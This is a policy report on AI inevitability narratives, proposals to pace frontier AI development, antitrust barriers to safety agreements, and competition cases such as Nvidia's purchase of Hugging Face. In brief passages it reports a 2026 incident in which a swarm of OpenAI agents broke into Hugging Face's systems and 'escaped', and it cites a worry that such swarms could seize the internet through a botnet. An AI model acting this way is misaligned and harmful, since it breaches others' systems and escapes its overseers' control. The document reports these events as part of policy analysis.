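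The technology industry supplied a smaller share of the witnesses than Leach suggests in describing them as overwhelmingly from that industry. In one place the paper counts ten of 16 participants as industry, although 21 people testified. It lists 17 witnesses for the first five hearings. Of those 17, eight belonged to industry alone, and two more, including Bengio, belonged to both industry and academia. Three of the eight ran small companies that make or detect synthetic media, whose interests differ from OpenAI's. The largest promise came from Russell, a professor, who valued success in building AGI at $14 quadrillion or more.

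It is also unclear who influenced whom. At the first hearing, months before Dally used the same image, Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. Believing that AI development was inevitable may have led senators to rule out a pause, but they still pursued regulation. In September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop advanced AI, an idea Altman had supported at the first hearing. Congress didn't pass it.

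Governments elsewhere use similar language. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, cite an earlier study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, although they wanted different things from it. Schwope and Schröder (2025), in *Beyond AI Futurism*, blame a handful of large companies, which in their view create and promote a fantasy that governments then accept. But they also note that governments depend on the promise of progress for much of their legitimacy. A government that needs economic growth therefore has its own reason to believe in AI, apart from what companies tell it.

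People who disagree with the companies also use deterministic language. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, none of them from a frontier developer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed up technology. DAIR, a research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, wants research to serve marginalised communities and defends the choice not to build harmful systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that each manifesto treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

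That standard seems too broad because it covers warnings that something will happen unless people act, which encourage action, as well as claims that it will happen whatever they do, which encourage giving up. Almost any campaign would count as deterministic if such warnings did, and DAIR's defence of refusing to build some systems is close to the opposite of calling them inevitable. The study also doesn't show that anyone in government absorbed these ideas. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviews to find out.

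News coverage is one plausible way that companies' statements shape expectations. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, and a third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, about twice as many as from academia. The articles appeared four years before ChatGPT, and industry's share of coverage could have risen or fallen since then. Company announcements have become bigger news, but journalists have also had lawsuits, job losses and safety incidents to write about.

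### Has the message worked on the public?

If the companies wanted to make people enthusiastic about rapid progress, they have mostly failed in the United States. AP-NORC (2026), a US polling centre, reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% of adults held this view, while only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

People elsewhere also want limits on AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, somewhat lower in Germany and Brazil, and lowest in South Africa and India, where it was still substantial. People who saw AI as a high risk, or who knew more about it, supported regulation more.

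Trust in technology companies made no significant difference to support for regulation. People who trust these companies might want less regulation if the companies had persuaded them that rules would ruin a wonderful future. But companies have also asked for some kinds of regulation, so people who trust them could reasonably support it. A survey taken at one time also can't show whether company statements changed anyone's mind.

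Some of the 64% who disapprove may have been influenced by the companies themselves, which have spent years telling people that AI could be catastrophic as well as wonderful.

A poll about the speed of AI development also doesn't measure whether people think they have a choice. Someone can dislike a future and still consider it unavoidable. Imagine two countries in which 64% of adults think AI is developing too fast. In the first, three quarters of those adults believe their government could slow it down; in the second, a quarter do. The poll results would be the same in both countries, but 48% of adults in the first would have a reason to demand that politicians act, compared with 16% in the second.

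The range of futures pursued may depend more on whether people believe they can change the course of AI than on whether they approve of it. People who expect superintelligence whatever they do may focus on adapting to it, by retraining or buying shares in chip companies, and they have little reason to support research on a different kind of AI. The survey question about speed doesn't capture that option either. It asks only how fast AI should develop, so respondents who want a different kind of AI, and don't mind how quickly it comes, have no good answer.

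Researchers could separate these beliefs by randomly assigning people to read that advanced AI is inevitable, that it depends on public choices, or nothing about its future. They could then ask separately whether people would welcome advanced AI, whether they think a democratic decision could prevent it, and whether they would support funding for alternatives. If the "inevitable" text reduced both belief that AI could be prevented and support for alternatives, but didn't make people more welcoming of AI, it would have produced resignation rather than approval.

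There is still no such evidence for the word "inevitable", but an older experiment tested messages about an AI race. In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), Zhang and Dafoe told Americans that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some participants then read a nationalist argument, others a warning about the dangers of an arms race, others an appeal to common humanity, and the rest nothing more. The messages barely changed opinions about military AI and cooperation with China, except that the warning reduced support for investing more in military AI.

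This suggests that race language doesn't automatically win support for racing. But even the people who read no argument had been told that a race was beginning, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the race idea itself. It also tested a single short text, four years before most people had used a chatbot. Hearing the same message from executives, senators and newspapers for years could have a larger effect, or people could get tired of it.

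### Is "inevitable" a political claim?

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the industry benefits when people accept its current path as inevitable. It says talk of AGI merges many separate technical questions into one approaching event, which lets companies present rules as obstacles, public money as a necessity and competition with China as a reason to hurry. AI Now thinks the public could choose another path, and that treating the industry's path as the only one is also a choice.

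Developers can reply that they are describing what they see. Lockwood quotes Amodei's claim that, behind the swings in public mood, there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Events since 2025 support that claim much better than they support AI Now's forecasts. AI Now wrote that no profit-making uses of AI existed or were even on the horizon. By 2026, Anthropic's revenue was well above its spending on compute. Anthropic has other costs, and developers as a group still lose money, but this revenue is hard to reconcile with AI Now's claim.

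A trend can be real and still depend on decisions. Lockwood compares Amodei's account to the way people have kept reinterpreting Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Chip companies planned their research around the prediction and spent heavily to keep up with it, so it served as a shared schedule as well as a forecast. AI's progress likewise depends on companies tripling their spending on compute in a year. The trend is good evidence that AI will keep improving if the money keeps coming, but much weaker evidence about which abilities developers should pay for.

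Developers also point out that they warn the public about their own products. OpenAI describes the risks of superintelligence as potentially catastrophic, a warning that would be unusual in advertising. Critics answer that such warnings make the product sound powerful and its makers sound responsible. Warnings can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

One way to judge whether a company's warning about AI is sincere is by how much money it costs the company. Publishing an essay about danger costs almost nothing. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale for two months, it presumably gave up revenue, although it also gained publicity and goodwill from the large companies that got early access. By this standard, at least some of the warnings look sincere. But sincerity doesn't settle the political question of who should build AI, since an executive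 can honestly believe that AI is dangerous, that someone will build it anyway, and that their own company should be the one to do it.

The weakest part of that reasoning is "someone will build it anyway", and market concentration weakens it further. Suppose each developer able to build a dangerous model has an 80% chance of deciding not to, independently of the others. With 50 such developers, the chance that all of them hold back is about one in 70,000. With five, it is about one in three. Five developers could also talk to each other, and they all depend on a few suppliers of chips and chip-making machines that governments can regulate. Chinese developers complicate this, as Amodei argues, and cheaper computing will eventually let more organisations train such models. For now, though, market concentration makes the future these few companies describe easier to avoid, even though it also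 gives them much of their influence over what people expect.

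## Would safety agreements among leading developers narrow the alternatives?

Five developers can agree to slow down far more easily than fifty can, and in 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed that the industry do so. Some possible agreements would help other companies catch up, while others would shut them out.

### What the developers proposed

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. By the end of that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI slowed work on its most advanced models to strengthen their safeguards, according to NPR's *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* (2026). In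 a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on the leading AI companies to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out a plan on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors, and the Hugging Face incident showed how a swarm of misaligned agents can behave. Amodei worries that, 6 to 12 months on, a similar swarm might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The plan has three steps:

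1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.

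In June, OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI. On 21 September, it called for US-led international technical standards for frontier AI, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) moved from an agreement towards legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace at the frontier. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

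How a limit defines capability matters for the variety of research, because limiting one measure would probably move money towards whatever that measure leaves out. For example, a limit on how well models predict text wouldn't directly restrict a world model or a successor to AlphaFold, so some money might go to neglected directions. It might also go to other ways of improving the same language models.

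### Why rivals can't simply agree

US antitrust law is stricter about agreements between competitors than about decisions a company makes alone. OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to slow down in August, but if it had agreed with Anthropic that both would slow down, a court might have seen a conspiracy to keep better products from their customers.

Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which asks whether an agreement does more to harm competition or to help it. A safety benefit doesn't fit easily into either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the claim that competition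 itself was harmful.

An agreement to slow AI development also has a precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large US carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. The carmakers were allegedly delaying a product that would have made cars cleaner, whereas AI developers would be delaying one because it might be dangerous, but both cases involve rivals agreeing not to out-innovate each other.

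Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust cases may deter even useful cooperation, such as joint safety tests. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC could reduce that fear without new legislation by issuing guidance that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a bipartisan bill that would create a narrow antitrust exemption for AI developers that share information about threats, according to Mills. Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill. Congress apparently still hadn't passed an exemption by 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether AI companies needed one.

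Most of these experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a specific plan. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives wouldn't keep AI safe. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the experts itself, so their answers are more useful for understanding the arguments than for judging how common each view is in the profession.

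The Banks–Schiff exemption also seems much narrower than what the developers are proposing. It would presumably let OpenAI tell its rivals how its agents escaped, but not let the companies promise each other not to train better models. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. If Congress set the limits, developers could obey them without making agreements with each other, which would avoid most of the antitrust problem. But Congress is slow, a criticism Amodei makes of political institutions generally in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

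### Ceilings, speed limits and licences

Suppose the leading developer's best model scores 100 on a capability scale and a follower's scores 70. Without rules, the leader gains 30 points a year and the follower 20. The table shows their scores after two years under different rules. The figures are invented.

| Rule | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 160 | 110 | 50 |
| Nobody may go above 120 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
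| Nobody may gain more than 10 a year | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| A licence is needed above 100, and only the leader gets one | 160 | 100 | 60 |

A ceiling helps followers most, since the leader has to stop and wait. A ceiling that rose as developers demonstrated safeguards would help followers only if each level lasted long enough for them to reach it. If the leader could pass every test at once, it would not have to wait, and the ceiling would work more like a licensing requirement.

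Limiting every developer to the same pace would keep the gap between the leader and its followers at its current size. A rule that limited only models more capable than today's best would be better for competition, because followers could still catch up. Amodei's proposed limit on self-improvement could also keep the gap from growing, because it would weaken the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra described, in which the best model helps build the next one.

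Licences can shut followers out even if the licensing office treats everyone fairly. Suppose approval takes six months and a developer spends $50 million a month while it waits. An established company can cover this from sales of its previous model, but a newcomer with nothing on the market needs another $300 million from investors, and its model may be out of date by the time it's approved. A draft Senate bill would create a similar power by letting the federal government block unsafe models, and would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The blocking power would be less restrictive than a licence if companies could release a model unless the government objected, and about as restrictive if they had to wait for an answer.

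Some rules would prevent developers from releasing open-weight models above a set threshold. A requirement to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would do this, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. That may be justified for a model that helps build biological weapons. But open-weight models also create much of the pressure that keeps prices down and give builders an alternative to their current suppliers, so it matters a lot where the threshold is set.

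Konwinski wants top researchers to be able to reach the frontier without joining one of a handful of private companies. They could not do this if only companies with products and customers could get a licence, even if a public body paid for the compute.

A ceiling is hard to maintain if some developers stay outside the agreement. An agreement that covers only democratic countries would let Chinese developers catch up and then exceed the ceiling. That would add contenders at the frontier, but it would probably end the agreement. Amodei therefore favors both coordinating with China and keeping export controls, which restrict the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy.

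### What compliance costs

Following safety rules also costs money, and part of the cost is the same for any developer. Suppose testing, audits and legal work cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, and 20% for one with $100 million. If the smaller company would otherwise have had a 15% profit margin, it now makes a loss.

Lawmakers can deal with much of this by exempting small companies. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so those duties wouldn't apply to the smaller company in the example. With a threshold, however, a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million has to pay the whole $20 million. That is 4% of its revenue, which is a burden but probably wouldn't stop a company from growing.

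For a newcomer at the frontier, compliance costs should be compared with training costs rather than revenue. If it spends $2 billion on compute, $20 million for compliance adds only 1%. Compliance costs are therefore unlikely to keep a company out of frontier development, unless the rules also cause delays. They are a much bigger problem for specialists that would never come near the frontier, if a badly written rule covers them.

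Europe's general privacy law, the GDPR, provides some evidence about how rules affect variety. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019, and found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of these apps cost very little to make, so even a modest legal burden could decide whether they were worth keeping. Frontier models cost far more to make, so the result is a better warning about rules that reach the makers of small AI products than about rules for companies that spend billions.

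### Motives and effects

Much of the criticism of the 2026 proposals concerns the motives behind them. *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (Barrett, 2026) calls the executives' warnings misdirection. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Hanley and Rao want safety talks to continue under a structure that can serve until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Mills reports that critics also say Anthropic and OpenAI designed their proposals partly to protect themselves from smaller rivals, and mentions Aidan Gomez, the head of the smaller developer Cohere, in connection with this dispute.

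An executive's sincerity is a poor guide to what their proposed rule would do. A licence proposed by someone honestly frightened of AI might shut newcomers out, and a ceiling might help them even if a cynic proposed it. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Researchers could test the part of Karpf's argument that concerns the proposals' effects.

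Karpf objects that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. If Anthropic already spends $20 million a year on this work, the law would add nothing to its costs, while a rival that spends nothing would have to start spending the full amount. That would give Anthropic an advantage, whatever its reasons for supporting the law. It would also remove a disadvantage Anthropic has now, because the rival saves money by skipping the tests. Which description is fairer depends on whether the tests make AI safer.

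Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would achieve much. Bank supervisors can work inside a bank because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An AI evaluator without that backing would sit beside employees who may earn $400,000 in an entry-level job. An evaluator paid $80,000 would have a strong reason to apply for a job at the company, and so to avoid annoying it. Karpf compares such evaluators to the accountants at Arthur Andersen, who failed to stop the fraud at Enron. The obvious remedies are public funding for evaluators, legal powers, and a waiting period before they can join a company they have inspected.

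If Karpf is right about evaluators, they threaten competition less than other critics fear, because weak inspections are cheap to pass. The danger would be that governments treat these inspections as a substitute for real oversight. Karpf prefers government enforcement and cites former FTC chair Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Established companies have used safety standards to block an alternative before. In 1980, the US association that writes a widely used electrical safety code voted on whether to approve plastic tubes for wiring in buildings. Makers of steel tubes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be held liable under antitrust law for packing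 the meeting.

The parallel for AI would be a standard written around today's language models. A developer of world models might have no way to pass a test based on chat transcripts, even if its system were safer. A standard would leave more room for other methods if it described the harm to prevent and let each developer choose how to show that its system avoids that harm. Inspectors would find such a standard harder to apply. Preventing the biggest developers from dominating the committee that writes the standard would also help.

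There is still little direct evidence about AI rules, but SB 53 could provide some. If many developers kept their revenue just below $500 million, or sold themselves to a larger company on reaching it, the law would be discouraging growth. If new developers kept passing $500 million at about the same rate as before, the fear that rules like this one exclude them would look exaggerated.

### What a race could close off

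The case for an agreement is that a developer may want to slow down but would be worse off doing so alone. Suppose two developers each expect a payoff of 50 if both slow down and 40 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 20 and the other gets 60. Each does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both end up with 40 although both would prefer 50. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes developers in roughly this position, asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

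Supporters of pacing argue that an unchecked race also removes alternatives, possibly for good. Suppose people could pursue ten directions for AI, each worth 1 unit a year for a century, for a total of 1,000 units. An agreement that blocks two of them for five years loses 10 units. If it also lowers the chance of an early catastrophe that ends all ten by two percentage points, it saves 20 units, which is more than it loses. But if the two directions never recover, the agreement loses 200 units, and it would have to lower that chance by 20 points to make up for the loss.

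How long the rules last therefore matters as much as how strict they are. This is a good argument for limits that expire unless lawmakers renew them. It is also why people who disagree about the risk of catastrophe will disagree about pacing, even if they agree on how pacing affects competition.

The benefit depends on what developers do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of agents. Today's models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. More time would also let the public debate how to use AI, but only if governments organised that debate.

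A slower pace might even encourage research on alternatives. In the example based on Acemoglu's model, a researcher who has an 80% chance of being overtaken spends 0.8% of their time on the alternative technology, which will become profitable later. If slower progress cut that chance to 20%, the share would rise to 7.5%. But slowing everything down could also keep today's technology in use for longer. If the chance of the alternative taking over also fell, from 50% to 25%, the share would be only 1.5%. A slowdown would do more for alternatives if it applied to the largest language models and not to every new kind of AI.

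### One project instead of four

Another proposal would replace the race with a single frontier project, led by the United States and run jointly by allied governments and private companies. Its author estimates that it could reduce perhaps four frontier projects to one. China would presumably continue its own, so the project wouldn't have a worldwide monopoly.

The arguments for and against combining frontier AI projects into one rest on the same arithmetic. Suppose each of four projects has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model by mistake, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 34%, and having a single project would cut it to 10%. Now suppose an unusual but good idea has a 30% chance of winning over the managers of any one project, again independently. The chance that at least one project funds it would fall from 76% with four projects to 30% with one.

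A single project could fund several teams with different methods, and might have more reason to do so than four rivals racing toward the same goal. It would also avoid duplicate training runs, which would free compute for other work. But it would have to choose variety deliberately, and researchers whose idea it rejected would have nowhere else in the allied countries to test it at that scale. Fewer alternatives would be lost if the project controlled only the most dangerous training runs and left the rest open to anyone, or if it reserved a fixed share of its compute for outsiders whose proposals its managers couldn't veto.

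## Can competition law keep alternatives open?

Competition law can help keep several independent companies in a market, so that a founder or researcher turned down by one can go to another, though it can't make any of them try an unusual idea. Merger review and action against abuse of dominance are long-established tools, while the other tools in this table mostly depend on newer laws or laws nobody has passed yet.

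| Tool | What triggers it | What it can require |
|---|---|---|
| Merger review | A deal above a legal threshold, or one an authority can call in | A ban, a sale of part of the business, or binding promises |
| Action against abuse of dominance | Harmful conduct by a dominant company | An end to the conduct, often with a fine |
| Interoperability and switching rules | A law that covers the company or service | Access for rival products and an easier exit for customers |
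| Non-discrimination duties | A law, or a condition of a merger | The same terms for rivals as for the company's own products |
| Separation | A law, or a court ruling against a monopoly | A sale of one business, or a ban on owning both |

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the site where most developers of open-weight models publish them. According to Nvidia's announcement, the platform has more than 18 million users, 3 million models and 200,000 companies. A small team with no sales force can post an odd new model there and find users. Ossowski (2026), in *Could NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face boost the EU's AI sovereignty?*, points out that the free models there are valuable to European companies that can't afford to train a frontier model, and to governments with data they don't want to send abroad.

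In the United States, companies must report large acquisitions and then wait while the authorities decide whether to investigate. To stop a deal, the authorities must persuade a court that it may substantially lessen competition. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the Justice Department has been asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". As of 29 October, the department had not announced a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth review, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

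Letina's result that mergers reduce the number of approaches applies to rivals, whereas Nvidia and Hugging Face are mostly supplier and distributor. The worry about their deal is that Nvidia could steer developers' choices. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raises the question of whether Nvidia will use the platform to direct developers to its own products, and Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) describes a debate over whether open models will come to favour Nvidia's chips.

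Rough arithmetic shows why the new owner's incentives would differ from the old one's. Hugging Face's annualised revenue is only about $150 million, according to an unsigned blog post, *After Dodging $27 Billion in Deals, Why Nvidia Must Face Antitrust Head-On* (2026), which cites The Information. Suppose changing the search rankings to favour models tuned for Nvidia's chips led one in a hundred of the 200,000 companies to spend another $50,000 a year on those chips. Nvidia would gain $100 million a year in sales. Even if the change annoyed enough customers to cost Hugging Face a fifth of its revenue, the loss would be $30 million. An independent Hugging Face would bear that loss and get none of the chip sales, so it would leave the rankings alone.

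Nvidia also has a good reason to keep the platform open. Google, Amazon and OpenAI are developing their own chips, while most people who run open-weight models still buy or rent Nvidia chips. Having more open models available therefore helps Nvidia, even if its competitors train them. The models are also easy to copy to another site, which limits how badly any owner could treat their developers. A research head at S&P Global told Axios that the platform "likely needs deeper pockets to scale".

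On balance, the deal seems to threaten variety in chips more than variety in models. Hugging Face maintains software that helps models run on chips from AMD and Intel. If Nvidia let that software fall behind, methods that suit a rival's chip would become harder to try, even if every model stayed on the site. This would be another instance of Hooker's hardware lottery, but the company with the winning hardware would also run the site where researchers exchange their models.

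Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will support every model builder and many kinds of chip, and that nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing power. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will become the central issue in the reviews. But the promise barely addresses rankings, default settings or how quickly Hugging Face fixes a fault on an AMD chip, and it doesn't cover what Nvidia could learn from watching which rival models developers download. According to the same blog post, Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in late 2025 because it wanted to stay neutral. If that is right, the company's managers thought even a minority stake was a risk.

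An authority could turn the pledge into a condition of approval, with published ranking rules, a barrier between Hugging Face's user data and Nvidia's sales staff, and an outside monitor. When Google bought Fitbit, the European Commission similarly required it to keep users' health data out of its advertising business for ten years. Researchers could also check Nvidia's conduct by comparing how often Hugging Face updates its software for AMD, Intel and Nvidia chips before and after the sale. Slower updates for AMD and Intel would be an early warning, though they might just mean that fewer people were using those companies' chips.

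### When a $13 billion deal is too small

Europe's merger rules apply automatically only when the companies' sales are large enough. The main test requires combined worldwide sales above €5 billion and EU sales above €250 million for each of at least two of the companies. Hugging Face's $150 million is about €130 million, so the deal would fail this test even if every customer were European. A second test lowers the €250 million to €100 million but adds conditions about sales in individual countries. To meet it, Hugging Face would need more than three quarters of its revenue from the EU. The deal almost certainly misses both tests, even though Nvidia is paying 86 times Hugging Face's revenue.

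Sales are a poor measure of the importance of a company that gives most of its product away, and many AI start-ups have hardly any sales. Some countries can review a deal even when the target's sales are low. Germany and Austria can go by the deal's price if the target does enough business there, and $12.9 billion is far above both countries' thresholds. Italy can call in some smaller deals for review if they seem to threaten competition. A country with the power to review a deal can then refer it to the Commission.

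Nvidia is challenging a referral of this kind in court. In 2024 it was buying Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software helps companies get more work out of their AI chips. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, urged the Commission to open a full investigation because it feared that Nvidia would deny the software to rival chip makers or sell it only with its own chips. Italy called the deal in and referred it to the Commission, which approved it without conditions.

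Nvidia sued anyway in January 2025, as Weil's *Catch me if you can* describes. The Run:ai purchase had already been approved, so Nvidia presumably had later purchases in mind. In a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina, the EU's top court had ruled in September 2024 that the Commission can't accept referrals from countries that lack the power to review a deal themselves. Italy did have such a power, but Nvidia argues that this power is loosely defined and discretionary, according to EUR-Lex's summary of its pleas. The General Court held a hearing in March 2026, and its ruling was due in December.

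If Nvidia wins, countries could still investigate small deals separately. In *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (Boyce, 2026), the Irish official Geoffrey Gray expects several authorities to review the same deal at different times. A large company could cope with repeated reviews more easily than a start-up waiting to be bought. The ruling would probably affect the Hugging Face deal less than a purchase like Run:ai, because Germany or Austria may be able to review the Hugging Face deal under their ordinary rules.

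A company can also obtain a start-up's technology and staff without buying the start-up. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two US senators, wrote to Nvidia about its $20 billion deal with Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired many of its key employees, including the chief executive. Groq still exists and can license the technology to others, but the people most able to develop it now work for its biggest rival. The Justice Department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to escape review. Nvidia could hardly have done the same with Hugging Face, because the models on its site are already free and its value lies in the site and its users.

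### Buying a rival to close it down

The best evidence that acquisitions can end research projects comes from medicine. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) followed about 16,000 drug projects. An acquired project was about 23% less likely to continue if the buyer already sold or was developing a drug that treated the same condition in the same way. The gap was larger when the buyer faced little competition or the patent on its own drug had a long time left to run, as one would expect if buyers were protecting their existing products.

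Both sides can gain from such a deal. In an invented example, a company earns $100 million from an old drug. A start-up could finish a rival drug for $40 million and earn $60 million from it, a profit of $20 million. The old drug's profit would then fall to $50 million. If the established company owned both drugs, they would bring in $130 million, or $90 million after the cost of finishing the new one. That is less than the $100 million it earns now, so it would stop the project after buying the start-up. At any price between $20 million and $50 million, both companies would be better off, but patients would have one drug instead of two.

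Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that between 5.3% and 7.4% of the acquisitions in their data were killer acquisitions. These tended to fall just below the value at which US companies must report a deal, so the authorities were less likely to see them.

Such purchases are probably less effective in AI than in drugs, because a drug patent can stop anyone else from continuing the project, while ideas about training models spread through papers and former employees. Buyers of AI start-ups also often want the staff and may move them to their own main product, which ends the start-up's direction even if nobody intended to suppress it. Nobody seems to have done a study of AI start-ups comparable to the one on drugs, and it would be difficult because no official register records when AI projects end.

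Blocking too many purchases could also discourage people from starting companies. Suppose an investor could put $10 million into a start-up that has a 5% chance of becoming worth $100 million on its own and a 20% chance of being sold for $40 million. The expected return is $13 million. If the law banned all such sales, it would fall to $5 million and the investor would stay away. If the law barred only sales to the dominant company, and the next bidder offered $30 million, the expected return would be $11 million and the start-up would still get its money. A rule aimed at dominant buyers therefore discourages investment much less when there are other bidders. Hugging Face, for example, had reportedly drawn interest from both Microsoft and Salesforce.

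Merger review can sometimes protect research directly. When the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, the European Commission made DuPont sell most of its pesticide research organisation because it feared that the merged company would try to develop fewer new products. An authority could require a similar sale if two frontier developers merged, provided it could find a buyer able to pay for the compute.

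### When a dominant company shuts others out

Having a large share of a market is legal, but a dominant company breaks the law if it uses its position to exclude rivals, for example by refusing to sell one product to customers unless they buy another. US officials investigating Nvidia are asking whether it offered larger allocations of chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to a Reuters report relayed by 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. If it did, a customer short of chips might accept a processor it didn't want, and a rival with a better design would lose the sale. The investigation has not led to any finding of wrongdoing. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a French investigation of the company was nearly finished in July.

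A successful case could keep alternative chips on the market, and with them some alternative methods, but it might come too late. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion, partly because Intel had paid computer makers to delay or limit products that used AMD's processors. Paul, Weiss' *EU Court Reduces Intel's Fine for Naked Restrictions in CPU Market* reports that a court was still recalculating the fine in December 2025. Google's appeals against the Commission's 2018 Android decision also took years to end, according to Law360's *EU Top Court Upholds €4.1B Google Android Fine*. A start-up that lost its customers to an illegal practice would have closed long before then, and the fine wouldn't help it reopen, because the money goes to the public budget.

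Authorities can move faster by suspending a practice while they investigate. In December 2025, Italy suspended Meta's exclusion of rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, a few months after Meta announced it. This approach risks suspending a practice that later turns out to be harmless, but in a market that changes this fast, making that mistake occasionally may be better than taking ten years too long to reach the right decision.

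### Access, equal terms and separation

Lawmakers can also set rules in advance, so that nobody has to prove harm case by case. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open certain features to competitors, which could give a start-up's assistant some of the access to Android that Gemini has. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch to another provider. Both laws help people build different applications, but they do much less for someone with a new way of training models, who needs compute more than access to phones. If regulators design an interface around today's chat assistants, it could even make it harder for a different kind of assistant to work with the platform. Malicious agents can also exploit any access that platforms open to competitors' agents.

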